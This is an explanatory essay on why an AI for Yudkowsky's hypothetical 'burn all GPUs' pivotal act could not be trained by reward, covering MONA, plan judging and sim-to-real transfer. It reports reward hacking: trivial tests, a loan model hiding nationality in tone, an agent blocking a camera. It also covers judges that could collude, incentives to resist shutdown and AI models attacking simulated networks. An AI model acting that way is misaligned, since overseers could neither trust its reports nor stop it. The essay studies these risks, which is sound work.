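# Training an AI for a Destructive Task That Can Happen Only Once: The Missing Training Signal

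## What is the "burn all GPUs" task, and what would training an AI for it involve?

"Burn all GPUs" is a thought experiment in AI safety about an AI that could destroy every GPU, a type of computer chip, on Earth and nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the example in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Nobody has built such an AI, and Yudkowsky does not propose that anyone should. The example illustrates a general difficulty with training, because developers often train an AI by letting it try a task repeatedly and rewarding the better attempts, but this task could happen only once.

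A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images on screens, and it does many simple calculations at once. Training a large neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, takes an enormous amount of this arithmetic, so AI companies fill data centres with tens of thousands of GPUs. Without those chips, nobody could train a large new system, at least until someone replaced them. The halt might not last, because ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic more slowly, factories can make more chips, and better algorithms may need fewer. In the online discussion of the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky described a task that allows for this, which is to destroy the GPU farms and then prevent anyone from assembling a new system out of more than one networked GPU.

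Yudkowsky calls an action on that scale a *pivotal act*. The blog post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and complains that most people picked up the term from context after MIRI released the 2021 conversations. In practice, the term means an action large enough to prevent anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Curing cancer would not count, and neither would wrecking the world's chip factories, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same danger again.

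Yudkowsky thinks an act like this is needed because he expects AI capable of destroying the world to spread. Once one company or government has it, he expects several others to have it within a few months or years, and sooner or later one of them will let its AI do so. Restraint by the careful ones would only delay this. He therefore argues that whoever gets there first must use their AI in the interval to stop everyone else. An AI too weak to be dangerous could not do the job, he adds, because if it were that easy, people could do it now without any AI. Other researchers dispute that safety depends on a single act, but the thought experiment assumes that it does.

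*AGI Ruin* says explicitly that burning GPUs is not the plan. Yudkowsky calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would require. He uses it as an example because every act he thinks would work lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will discuss seriously in public, and he wants one he can disown if somebody takes offence. He can disown it honestly because it is also a poor choice on technical grounds. Microscopic machines would have to hunt for chips across the open world, and keeping them harmless there would be needlessly hard. In 2021 he told Ngo that he had an easier but equally unmentionable act in mind, and did not say what it was. In public, he has called for a policy instead. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* describes his opinion piece in TIME, which urged the world to shut down all large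 GPU clusters and cap the computing power that a system may use for training.

The GPU example is an overestimate in that some of its difficulties are specific to it, and a cleverer choice of act might avoid them. But any act that stops every AI project on Earth would be very large and hard to undo, and those features make training difficult.

### Training by reward

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. A robot arm learning to stack blocks illustrates all the parts of this method.

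The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to turn its observations, such as the positions of its joints and the blocks, into its next movement. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and numbers inside it called parameters determine the movement. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the scattered blocks to a finished tower or the end of the allotted time. A program or a person gives what happens in the episode a score, called the *reward*. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

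Then comes the *update*, which changes the parameters in the light of the score. In its simplest form it looks like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, $G$ is the total reward of the episode and $b$ is the total reward the policy usually gets. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the policy $\pi_\theta$ more likely to choose action $a$ after observation $o$. If the attempt went better than usual, $G - b$ is positive and the update makes its actions more likely, while a worse attempt makes them less likely. The robot can learn to grip a block without anyone explaining how. But everything it learns about stacking from its attempts has to come through $G$, the *training signal*, which measures how good an attempt was, so the parameters can't be updated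 without a value for $G$.

Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, give an example of how much practice such training can take. They started with a robot that could already move a single cube to a chosen spot. They left that skill unchanged and trained two policies around it in simulation, one that chooses the next cube and one that adjusts the robot's movements so that it does not hit the cubes already standing. The reward was a small amount at every step, in proportion to the share of cubes in place, plus a bonus the first time each cube reached its place and a larger one when all of them had. It did not specify routes or grips. A training run on the larger of their robots took 500 million steps, across 2,048 simulated scenes at once, and finished within ten hours. That robot receives 20 commands a second, so a single physical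 machine would have needed more than nine months of nonstop stacking and several hundred thousand attempts.

The content of those attempts matters as much as their number. In the stacking task, every training scene held between one and seven cubes. The larger robot still completed its three-high stacks in 98 per cent of simulated trials with ten cubes, but in only 48 per cent with thirty. A smaller arm in the same study had a success rate of 63 per cent with seven cubes and 3 per cent with twelve. Reward directly shapes behaviour only in situations that come up during training, and the policy's behaviour in other situations is a by-product, though sometimes a good one.

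### What the AI would have to learn

An AI for the GPU task would have to find and disable the right hardware, harm nothing else, and stop when it had finished or when its operators told it to. Finding and disabling the hardware depends on *capability*, which means whether an AI can do a task. Harming nothing else and stopping depend on *alignment*, which means whether the AI does the task as its operators intend, within the limits they set. Avoiding harm also takes some capability, since a clumsy AI might wreck a hospital's computers by mistake. Such damage is an alignment failure only if the AI had the skill to avoid it.

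Even the capability half depends on specifying which hardware to target. GPUs are in games consoles and laptops as well as data centres. One participant in the discussion of the 2021 debate proposed targeting anything that can do more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, excluding humans, since some estimates of the human brain reach that level.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI cannot simply lack the ability to do the wrong thing. He compares the idea to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which wouldn't work because whatever it learns about driving red cars also applies to blue ones. An AI that could reach and disable every GPU on Earth could likewise reach and disable much else, so its restraint would have to come from how it uses its abilities. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI that carried out some pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing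 more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods fall short of even that.

A harmless experiment with a simulated robot shows how training can improve an AI's skill while making its aim worse. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a second AI that judged each attempt from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, which alone would have made the training look good, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. The increase was 15.7 points when counting every attempt that pulled the wrong drawer further open, including those that also opened the right one. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's own record of whether the robot had done the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. In a stacking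 task with a decoy cube, training with the flawed reward raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent in one of three layouts.

The cube-stacking reward has a similar but less obvious gap. Mattes and colleagues included no penalty for knocking cubes over and did not need one, because a toppled cube is no longer in place and the score drops. But the reward would not change if the arm broke a camera standing on the table. A policy learns to spare the things its reward counts. In the GPU task, it would have to spare almost everything except GPUs, and checking that a proposed design did so would be slow. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay that revisits Yudkowsky's list, guessed that people might need months or years to understand such a system well enough to know that it would attack only GPUs, and not people or the AI's own off-switch.

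The cube-stacker often failed to stop properly once it had built the tower. When Mattes and colleagues moved a stacking policy from simulation to a real arm, it put all five cubes in place in eight runs out of ten. In three of those eight, the arm kept holding the last cube near the top of the finished tower. It let go in the other five, but in two of them only after a long delay, once of about two minutes. In training, an episode had ended as soon as every cube was in position, even if the gripper still held the last one, so nothing the arm did afterwards had ever affected its reward. The researchers note that requiring the release during training would fix this. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses a stricter definition of success, counting a stack only if it stands for at least three seconds after the gripper has let go and moved away.

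A system can also go on too long because nothing signals that it has finished. *HexaShell* (2026) describes an AI agent that controlled a two-armed robot and stacked all eight pieces of a tower with 415 of its 1,050 steps left. The episode did not end, and the agent took the top of the tower apart to "try a three-level tower" and scored 10 out of 100 points. This problem is worse for the GPU task if the AI must also prevent new clusters, as in Yudkowsky's fuller version, because the job then never ends and stopping depends entirely on an outside order.

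Obeying such an order has to be learned separately, and is harder to learn. An AI that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will tend to rate shutdown badly, because it can't serve the goal once it is shut down. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI looked for a formal design for an AI that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to get itself switched off, and did not find one. Some researchers have since suggested accepting that side effect by making shutdown the AI's main goal, as a failsafe, and the useful work its second. Without a formal design, obedience to a shutdown order would have to come from training, and so from some reward. MIRI's failure does not prove that training could never produce it.

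That reward is easy to compute for blocks on a table. A simulator holds the position of every cube, and a short program can check whether the tower stands, whether anything fell and whether the gripper has opened. Rewards for the GPU task are harder to obtain. A reward for capability requires attempts that actually disable hardware, and a count of how much. A reward for harming nothing else requires a record of everything that should have survived. A reward for stopping requires occasions when the AI could continue, receives the order to halt, and leaves someone able to score what it does next.

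## Why can the real act not be practised and rewarded?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI learning by trial and error to build something like microscopic chip-hunting machines might need a million failed attempts, which no developer could afford in the real world. The AI would have to learn in a cheap, safe setting and then act in an expensive, dangerous one. The argument ends, "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs." But even a developer with unlimited money would face four obstacles to practising for the *decisive deployment*, the single occasion on which the AI performs the real act.

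### Obstacles that money would not remove

Learning by trial and error requires making errors, and some errors in this task would be permanent. A simulated robot can knock over its tower hundreds of thousands of times because the blocks are easy to put back. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random. Still, a company that loses one drone can buy another and learn from the crash. A mistake in the GPU task could shut down hospitals across a continent, and in the case that worries Yudkowsky most, it would kill the people who might have learned from it. He adds that this rules out the obvious way of training alignment, which is to let a dangerous AI act, see whether it kills or deceives its operators, and penalize it if it does.

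Yudkowsky's explanation for the line about 1,000 tries is that people would notice. Even if a failed attempt did no lasting harm, and the AI only disabled the chips in one data centre before stalling, other owners would disconnect their machines and put guards on the doors, and governments would look for whoever was responsible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond to a developer that might take over the world. The developer might never get a second attempt, and if it did, its opponents would be ready. An AI can practise stacking blocks a thousand times because earlier attempts don't change the task. Each attempt on the world's GPUs would change how people defended them, so a lesson from one attempt could be wrong by the next.

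Success would also end the practice, because it would leave no GPUs to practise on, so the developer could repeat the act only after failed attempts. To practise again after a success, it would have to wait for the world to build more GPUs, which would bring back the danger that the act was supposed to end. The developer would probably have lost its own GPUs too, and would have to compute the update on slower processors.

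The last obstacle is that even if someone recorded the whole event and scored it perfectly, the score would arrive too late to help. A developer could partly get round this when the act takes days, by scoring the smaller acts within it as they happen, much as the cube-stacking policy received some reward at every step. After disabling the first ten thousand chips, the AI might be better at disabling the next ten thousand. But this would mainly improve the part of the task that repeats. The AI reaches the end of the job only once, so it can't practise stopping there. People might also need weeks to trace a hospital's failure back to something the AI did on the first morning.

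### What the policy could learn from a single episode

The formula for learning from reward makes the timing problem exact. The update in the previous section changed the policy after one action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* derives the version for whole episodes, called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

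Here $J(\theta)$ is the average total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that average fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over episodes played by the current policy. As before, $G$ is an episode's total reward. The sum adds up, over every step $t$, the directions that would make the actions taken more likely. In practice, the training process runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each episode's direction by its reward, averages the results, and moves the parameters slightly in that average direction.

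The formula doesn't describe how the world works, because the terms for the world's responses do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the derivation. A developer can therefore train a robot to grip without writing down the physics of friction. The world affects the result only through what the policy observes after each action in an episode and the value of $G$. If the developer can't run episodes in the world, this method has no other way to give the policy information about it.

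Suppose $G$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the policy starts out succeeding once in 1,000 attempts. Its first success will take 1,000 episodes on average, but there is a chance of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, that the first 1,000 will all fail. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one success, the developer would need about 3,000 episodes. Until the first success, every $G$ is 0, so the average is 0 and the parameters don't change. Scoring each failure as −1 would not help. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to one, so making some less likely makes others more likely, and if every attempt gets the same score, these changes cancel out on average.

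One success also provides little training. For example, a policy might make a single yes-or-no choice, with the log-odds of choosing correctly as its only parameter. If its chance of success starts at 1 in 1,000 and the step size is 1, one rewarded success raises that chance to about 2.7 in 1,000. The policy would need many more successes to become reliable.

Real training runs do get stuck at a success rate of zero. Verma (2026) devotes a chapter to the problem in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a puzzle in which ten paths of ten points each lead out from a centre, and the model has to name the path that ends at a given point. The model never got it right. They tried ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods meant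 to extract more from rare successes, such as scoring the individual steps of an answer, but the success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four worked on a version with three paths of three points, which the model could already solve about a fifth of the time. The model learned the hard puzzle only when the researchers mixed easier ones into its training, which means practising on a different task.

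Partial credit can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that never wrote a program that passed every test was rewarded for the share of tests it passed. This raised its rate of complete passes above zero, and further training on complete passes then made it reliable. The equivalent for the GPU task would be a reward for the share of GPUs disabled. But while a program that passes only some of its tests is harmless, disabling even three-tenths of the world's GPUs would be one of the most destructive events in the history of computing, and it would be widely known.

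Let $\theta_0$ be the AI's parameters when the decisive deployment begins. These parameters determine how it chooses every action in the episode. After the episode ends, the developer calculates $G$ and uses it to compute new parameters, $\theta_1$, which would do a little better in a second episode. There is no second episode, so the update doesn't help, whether the AI succeeded or failed. Any skill at the task that the AI has under $\theta_0$ must come from training on something else.

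### Rewarding the plan instead of the act

The closest substitute is to have judges, either people or other AIs, score the AI's written plan before anyone carries it out, and to use that score in place of $G$. This avoids all four obstacles. A bad plan on paper harms nobody, outsiders need not learn of it, a good plan leaves the world's GPUs intact, and the score arrives before the act. The developer could train on as many plans as the judges had time to read. However, the score measures how good a plan looks to the judges, which may differ from how well it would work.

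Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method of this kind, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), for a different purpose. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, where a harmless-looking early action sets up a later cheat.

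In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that come after it. If disabling a check at step 2 lets the AI cheat at step 9, the reward for cheating also reinforces the action at step 2. MONA cuts that link. The action at step $i$ earns only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is any immediate reward and $r^A_i$, the *approval*, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The optimization is short-sighted, or myopic, while the overseer looks further ahead. The AI can still learn long plans this way, but it learns them from the overseer's opinion of each step and never from seeing where the steps led. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against basing approval on what actually happened afterwards. In the GPU task that costs nothing, since no outcome exists to look at.

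The MONA paper tested the method in three small settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so trivial that even a bad program could pass them. In some sets, every test had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though both versions received exactly the same feedback.

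The second setting tested whether the model would hide information. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and they penalized the model for mentioning it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It summarized a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and described the same finances in discouraging terms when the applicant was English. Its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing nationality, and they got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationality labels. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without that information, and swapping the labels made no difference.

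The third was a grid on which a simulated agent has to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, which ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version from the original project's published data. The agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes after ordinary training, but after MONA training it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

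These results show that an AI can learn a task of several steps without receiving credit for the final outcome, and may behave better as a result. But they don't yet provide a plan for burning GPUs. In the programming and loan settings, the last step still earned a reward based on a real result. In the grid, the approval came from a calculation that already contained the right way to do the task. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to this approval, the agent could still do well if they let it optimize several steps ahead, but no one has even a noisy version of the right answer for the GPU task.

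Heath tried the more realistic case, in which the judge has to learn what good behaviour looks like. He trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In his best run with a learned judge, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. The pilot was small, with at most about 3,000 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the low figure to too little training. The result is weak evidence against learned judges, but it also shows that an agent may avoid cheating only because it has not learned to do much.

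Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on where a step leads. With the loan applications, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. They concluded that approval has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, and they accept that this limits the AI to plans the overseer can appreciate. For example, an AI trained with MONA would probably never have found Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant.

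### Whether anyone could judge the plan

Three years before MONA, Yudkowsky objected to human grading partly because a score from human judges does not reliably measure alignment. An AI can earn a high score either by doing well or by fooling the judges, and the policy gradient reinforces both equally. Suppose that an AI writes a sound plan once in 1,000 attempts and a merely convincing one once in 100, and that the judges give both full marks. Ten of every eleven rewarded plans will then be merely convincing, and training will make such plans more common. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. The cabinet-opening robot in the previous section learned to open the wrong drawers because its AI judge sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

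MONA does not solve this problem, because it deals only with cheating that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained this way still has an incentive to make a human judge think that an action will turn out well. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. A developer could follow this advice while the AI drafts a plan section by section, but releasing the finished plan is a single step that does all the damage at once if the judges were wrong.

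Yudkowsky's other objections apply even if nobody has fooled the judges. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that an AI smarter than people will consider options they would never think of, so they can't check them all. He adds that its plan would take effect through a real world that people only partly understand. And if people cannot carry out a pivotal act today, a plan for one must rely on something the AI has worked out and they have not, so they won't know enough to trace its consequences. He concludes that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He gives the example of thirteenth-century engineers, who could have studied a correct design for an air conditioner without understanding why cold air would come out, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then.

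The usual reply is that checking is easier than inventing. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" and says that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A mediocre scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and someone who can't design a chip can still test whether it works. If the same holds for an AI's plans, the AI can supply the insight while people make the final decision. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies the ease of checking as the main difference between the two views, and says that changing this one assumption would bring the rest of its picture of AI mostly into line with Christiano's.

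Christiano's general claim is probably right, but checking can be easier than inventing and still be too hard. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Kempe was not trying to hide anything, whereas a misaligned AI might be. Many of the best examples of easy checking also rely on an experiment. A chip is easy to check because people can switch it on, but nobody can try out the GPU plan first.

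More recent evidence from computer security supports Christiano. A reviewer who revisited Yudkowsky's list in 2026 thought the claim about uncheckable plans was wrong. By then, AI systems were much better than the reviewer at finding security flaws. Much of their advantage came from speed and stamina, since they could read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases within minutes. Yet as of April 2026, the reviewer could have followed almost everything they did if they had explained it.

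This is a good answer to the idea that superior performance must be incomprehensible. An AI might outperform people simply because the job takes a million hours of ordinary work, and people could then check samples of that work. The answer is weaker for the GPU task. The reviewer relied on the AI to explain itself honestly, and in security work a person can usually confirm an explanation by running the program to see whether the flaw is there. A plan to disable hardware across the world might also be understandable in principle but take too long to check, if Yudkowsky is right that rivals would be only months behind.

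A 2025 experiment shows how far expert judgement of plans can stray even when nobody is trying to mislead the experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, took research ideas about language models, some by human experts and some by an AI, which other experts had already scored on paper. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, at an average of 103 hours per project, and had a new group of experts score the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The changes in the score for effectiveness, on a scale from 1 to 10, were very different:

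| Source of the idea | Score on paper | Score after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 |

On average, the experts judged the human ideas about right but rated the AI's ideas far too highly. The AI's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones before the projects were carried out and slightly lower afterwards, although the final difference was too small to be statistically reliable with 43 projects. For individual ideas, the scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. The AI was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a newer one might well have better ideas, but the experts' mistake matters more here. They overrated the AI's plans even though they were working in their own field and the projects were small enough to finish in three months. Si and colleagues found that reviewers who could see the experiments noticed weaknesses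 that the earlier reviewers had missed.

Judges would put more effort into a plan this important. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or whole research projects, since nobody has to produce it in real time. They also describe how a prediction market could fail. If traders noticed that a loan summary secretly conveyed nationality, they would correctly predict a high reward for it and bet accordingly. The overseer would see the high price and reward the summary without learning about the trick. Using another AI as the judge raises a similar worry, because it might see the flaw and not report it. Yudkowsky expects that two sufficiently intelligent AIs with different goals could even strike a bargain, in which the judge approves a dangerous design in return for a share of the designer's gains.

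A developer could reject every plan that the judges don't fully understand. MONA builds a version of that rule into training, and the rule makes sense wherever a merely good plan is enough. Here it would work only if some plan that people can fully understand is also powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project. Yudkowsky says flatly that no such plan exists. His evidence is that people have looked for one and not found it. That is some reason to doubt that one exists, but it falls well short of proof, especially since they looked without an AI that could search much faster.

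## Could a simulation supply the missing reward?

Practice in a simulation would avoid all four obstacles, as judging a written plan does, and would also produce an outcome, which the judges of a plan never see. The policy gradient is the same, except that the episodes come from the simulator and $G$ is the total reward in the simulated event. But this training improves the policy's results in the simulator, while the developer needs good results in the world.

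### From the simulator to the world

Robotics researchers face this problem whenever they train a robot in simulation, as with the cube-stacking arm. They call using such a policy on a real machine *sim-to-real transfer*. The *reality gap* is the set of differences between the simulator and the world that make the policy do worse in the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many of these differences. For example, simulators usually treat objects as perfectly rigid, simplify friction and ignore how batteries weaken under load. A policy can also earn a high score by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

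Developers have three main ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. They can measure properties of the real system, such as the weight of each part of an arm and the time a command takes to reach its motors, and set the simulator to match. They can vary the simulator's settings at random, a method called *domain randomization*. If the lighting, friction and delays differ in every episode, the policy has to learn behavior that works across all of them, and the real world may fall within that range. They can also train the policy further on data from the real robot, or mix real and simulated data from the start. Aljalbout and colleagues say that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can succeed if it copes with the differences.

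In an early success, OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation and used it to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used an automatic form of domain randomization, which widened the range of variations as the policy improved.

Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The policy first imitated a scripted controller in about 150,000 simulated scenes, then practised with a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 for anything else. For each update, the researchers chose 32 starting situations and ran eight attempts from each. They discarded any group of eight that all succeeded or all failed, because identical scores provide no training signal. Restarting from the same situation takes almost no effort in a simulator but, as they point out, is infeasible in the real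 world. The practice raised success in simulation from 67 to 83 per cent. On a real robot, in scenes it had never seen, the policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials without any training on real data.

The GPU task needs this kind of help, in which reward from simulated attempts produces real skill, but policies vary greatly in how well they transfer. Rayyan and colleagues also tested two variants of the imitation-only policy. One used a different network to interpret the camera images, and the other commanded absolute joint positions instead of changes in position. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares plain domain randomization with a version in which a large pretrained AI model guides the variations. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares a policy trained on real demonstrations with one trained on simulated demonstrations of the same task.

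| Policy | Success in simulation (%) | Success in reality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rayyan and colleagues, after practice with reward | 83 | 73.3 |
| The same, imitation only | 67 | 56.7 |
| Imitation only, different vision network | 42 | 0 |
| Imitation only, absolute joint positions | 45 | 0 |
| *DexSim2Real*, picking and placing, plain randomization | 93.2 | 71.5 |
| The same task, guided randomization | 96.8 | 92.3 |
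| *Zero-HLM*, real demonstrations | 31 | 40 |
| The same task, simulated demonstrations | 39 | 35 |

A developer with only the simulated scores would have expected either of the failed variants to work nearly half the time. Each failed all ten of its real trials at the full task. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a policy with a true success rate of 45 per cent has only about a 1 in 400 chance of failing ten times in a row. In *Zero-HLM*, the simulator ranked the two policies in the wrong order, although the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

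Other results vary just as widely. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies trained only on simulated data averaged a 25 per cent success rate on a real arm. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), policies trained on simulated data beat some trained on a large collection of real demonstrations, with each policy tested in 120 real trials. A large drop in performance between simulation and reality is therefore avoidable, but how much performance will drop is hard to predict without real trials.

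Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a procedure whose last steps are to test the policy in its real environment, adjust the simulator and train again. Rayyan and colleagues trained their policy without real data, but they still needed a real robot to find out that it worked and that two similar policies did not. The developer of an AI for the GPU task could not take those last steps.

### How small errors add up

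If each step of a simulator is nearly right, the simulator's overall predictions can be wrong by only a limited amount. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced this result in 2002 as the *simulation lemma*, which limits the error in a policy's expected total reward. The same kind of limit is easier to state for the chance of a particular outcome.

Suppose that the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most $e$, in every situation the policy might reach. The measure of error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probability the simulator gives to any event and the event's true probability. If the same policy runs for $H$ steps in the simulator and in the world, then the chance of any given final outcome differs between them by at most

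$$1-(1-e)^H \le He$$

Suppose the two run side by side, with their chance events matched as closely as possible. If the runs have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least $1-e$. They therefore agree throughout with probability at least $(1-e)^H$, so their final outcomes differ with probability at most $1-(1-e)^H$. The simpler limit, $He$, comes from adding up the maximum chance of a split at each step.

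With $e = 0.001$, the simpler limit after 50 steps is 5 percentage points, so a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the simulator will succeed at least 85 per cent of the time in the world. After 1,000 steps, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much the two runs still overlap. Their limit corresponds to the left-hand side of the formula and is 4.9 points after 50 steps and 63 after 1,000.

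They also prove that nobody can improve on their bound without further assumptions. Their proof uses two worlds, which for this task would correspond to a simulator in which nothing goes wrong and a reality in which each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent failure. Over 1,000 steps, a policy that always succeeds in the simulator would have a 37 per cent chance of succeeding in reality.

Robots usually do much better than this worst case. The cube-stacking arm passes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds, yet the real arm usually built its tower. One reason is that it can correct many of its errors. If a cube slips slightly, the arm can adjust at the next step. Some errors in the GPU task could also be corrected, but nobody could undo a death in a hospital, or an alarm that led every owner to disconnect their machines. Those errors are closer to the permanent failure in Lobel and Parr's example.

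*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how a simulator learns from data, since better mathematics cannot tighten the bound. Aljalbout and colleagues describe evidence that accuracy near high-reward situations matters more than uniform accuracy. That helps a developer who has data from those situations, but for this task they occur only during the destructive act.

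The same lack of data makes it impossible to measure $e$ for an act nobody has performed. To estimate $e$, a developer has to compare the simulator's predictions with what actually happens in the same situations. Two standard checks both need real runs. One replays a real robot's actions in the simulator and compares the two paths. The other tests whether policies that score well in the simulator also score well in reality.

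A developer could still check parts of the simulator against ordinary events, such as how a chip fails or how quickly data centre staff respond to an outage. But there is no record of the hour after half the world's data centres stop working. The bound requires $e$ to hold in every situation the policy might reach, and accurate predictions for the first 999 steps don't limit the error at the thousandth.

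### What a simulator of the act would need

The simulator would have to include GPUs whose locations the AI doesn't know. No complete list of the world's GPUs exists, and some are in private homes, warehouses and secret government facilities. Domain randomization suits this problem well, because the developer could train the AI on thousands of different maps so that it learned to search instead of memorizing locations. Knowing when to stop would be harder to learn. A simulator can count the remaining GPUs and end the episode at zero, but the real AI would have no such count. Aljalbout and colleagues warn about simulators whose rewards and stopping rules rely on information that the real system can't get.

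The simulated people and governments would have to respond to what the AI did. Even for ordinary robots, Aljalbout and colleagues say, simulated people are usually simple figures with preset movements and basic reactions, and a robot's control policy may learn to exploit the simulation's wrong assumptions. A developer could have language models play the engineers, officials and generals, which would be much more realistic, but their behaviour would still be a guess about an unprecedented event. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how strongly governments would react. The developer could train the AI on both predictions and many in between, but this would help only if the true response fell within that range.

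The simulator would also need to model physical side effects. A data centre might hold a hospital's records or help to run a power grid, and many of these connections go unnoticed until something breaks. The reward for harming nothing else can only count harm to things that the simulator contains. If nobody includes the hospital, the AI can disable the hospital's computers in every episode and still receive a perfect score.

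Finally, the simulator would have to contain the AI itself. Running a copy inside it is easy enough, but in the real event the AI might write new tools, copy itself, encounter other developers' AIs or lose some of the chips it runs on. How the act unfolds would depend on what all these systems could do, so a simulator built before the AI was finished might already be out of date.

### Practice in simulated networks

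Computer networks are easier to simulate than governments, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, which it describes as simulated networks built by experts to measure whether a model can carry out a complete attack without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for Zero Energy, the most difficult of the harder ranges that followed. It imitates a company with stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

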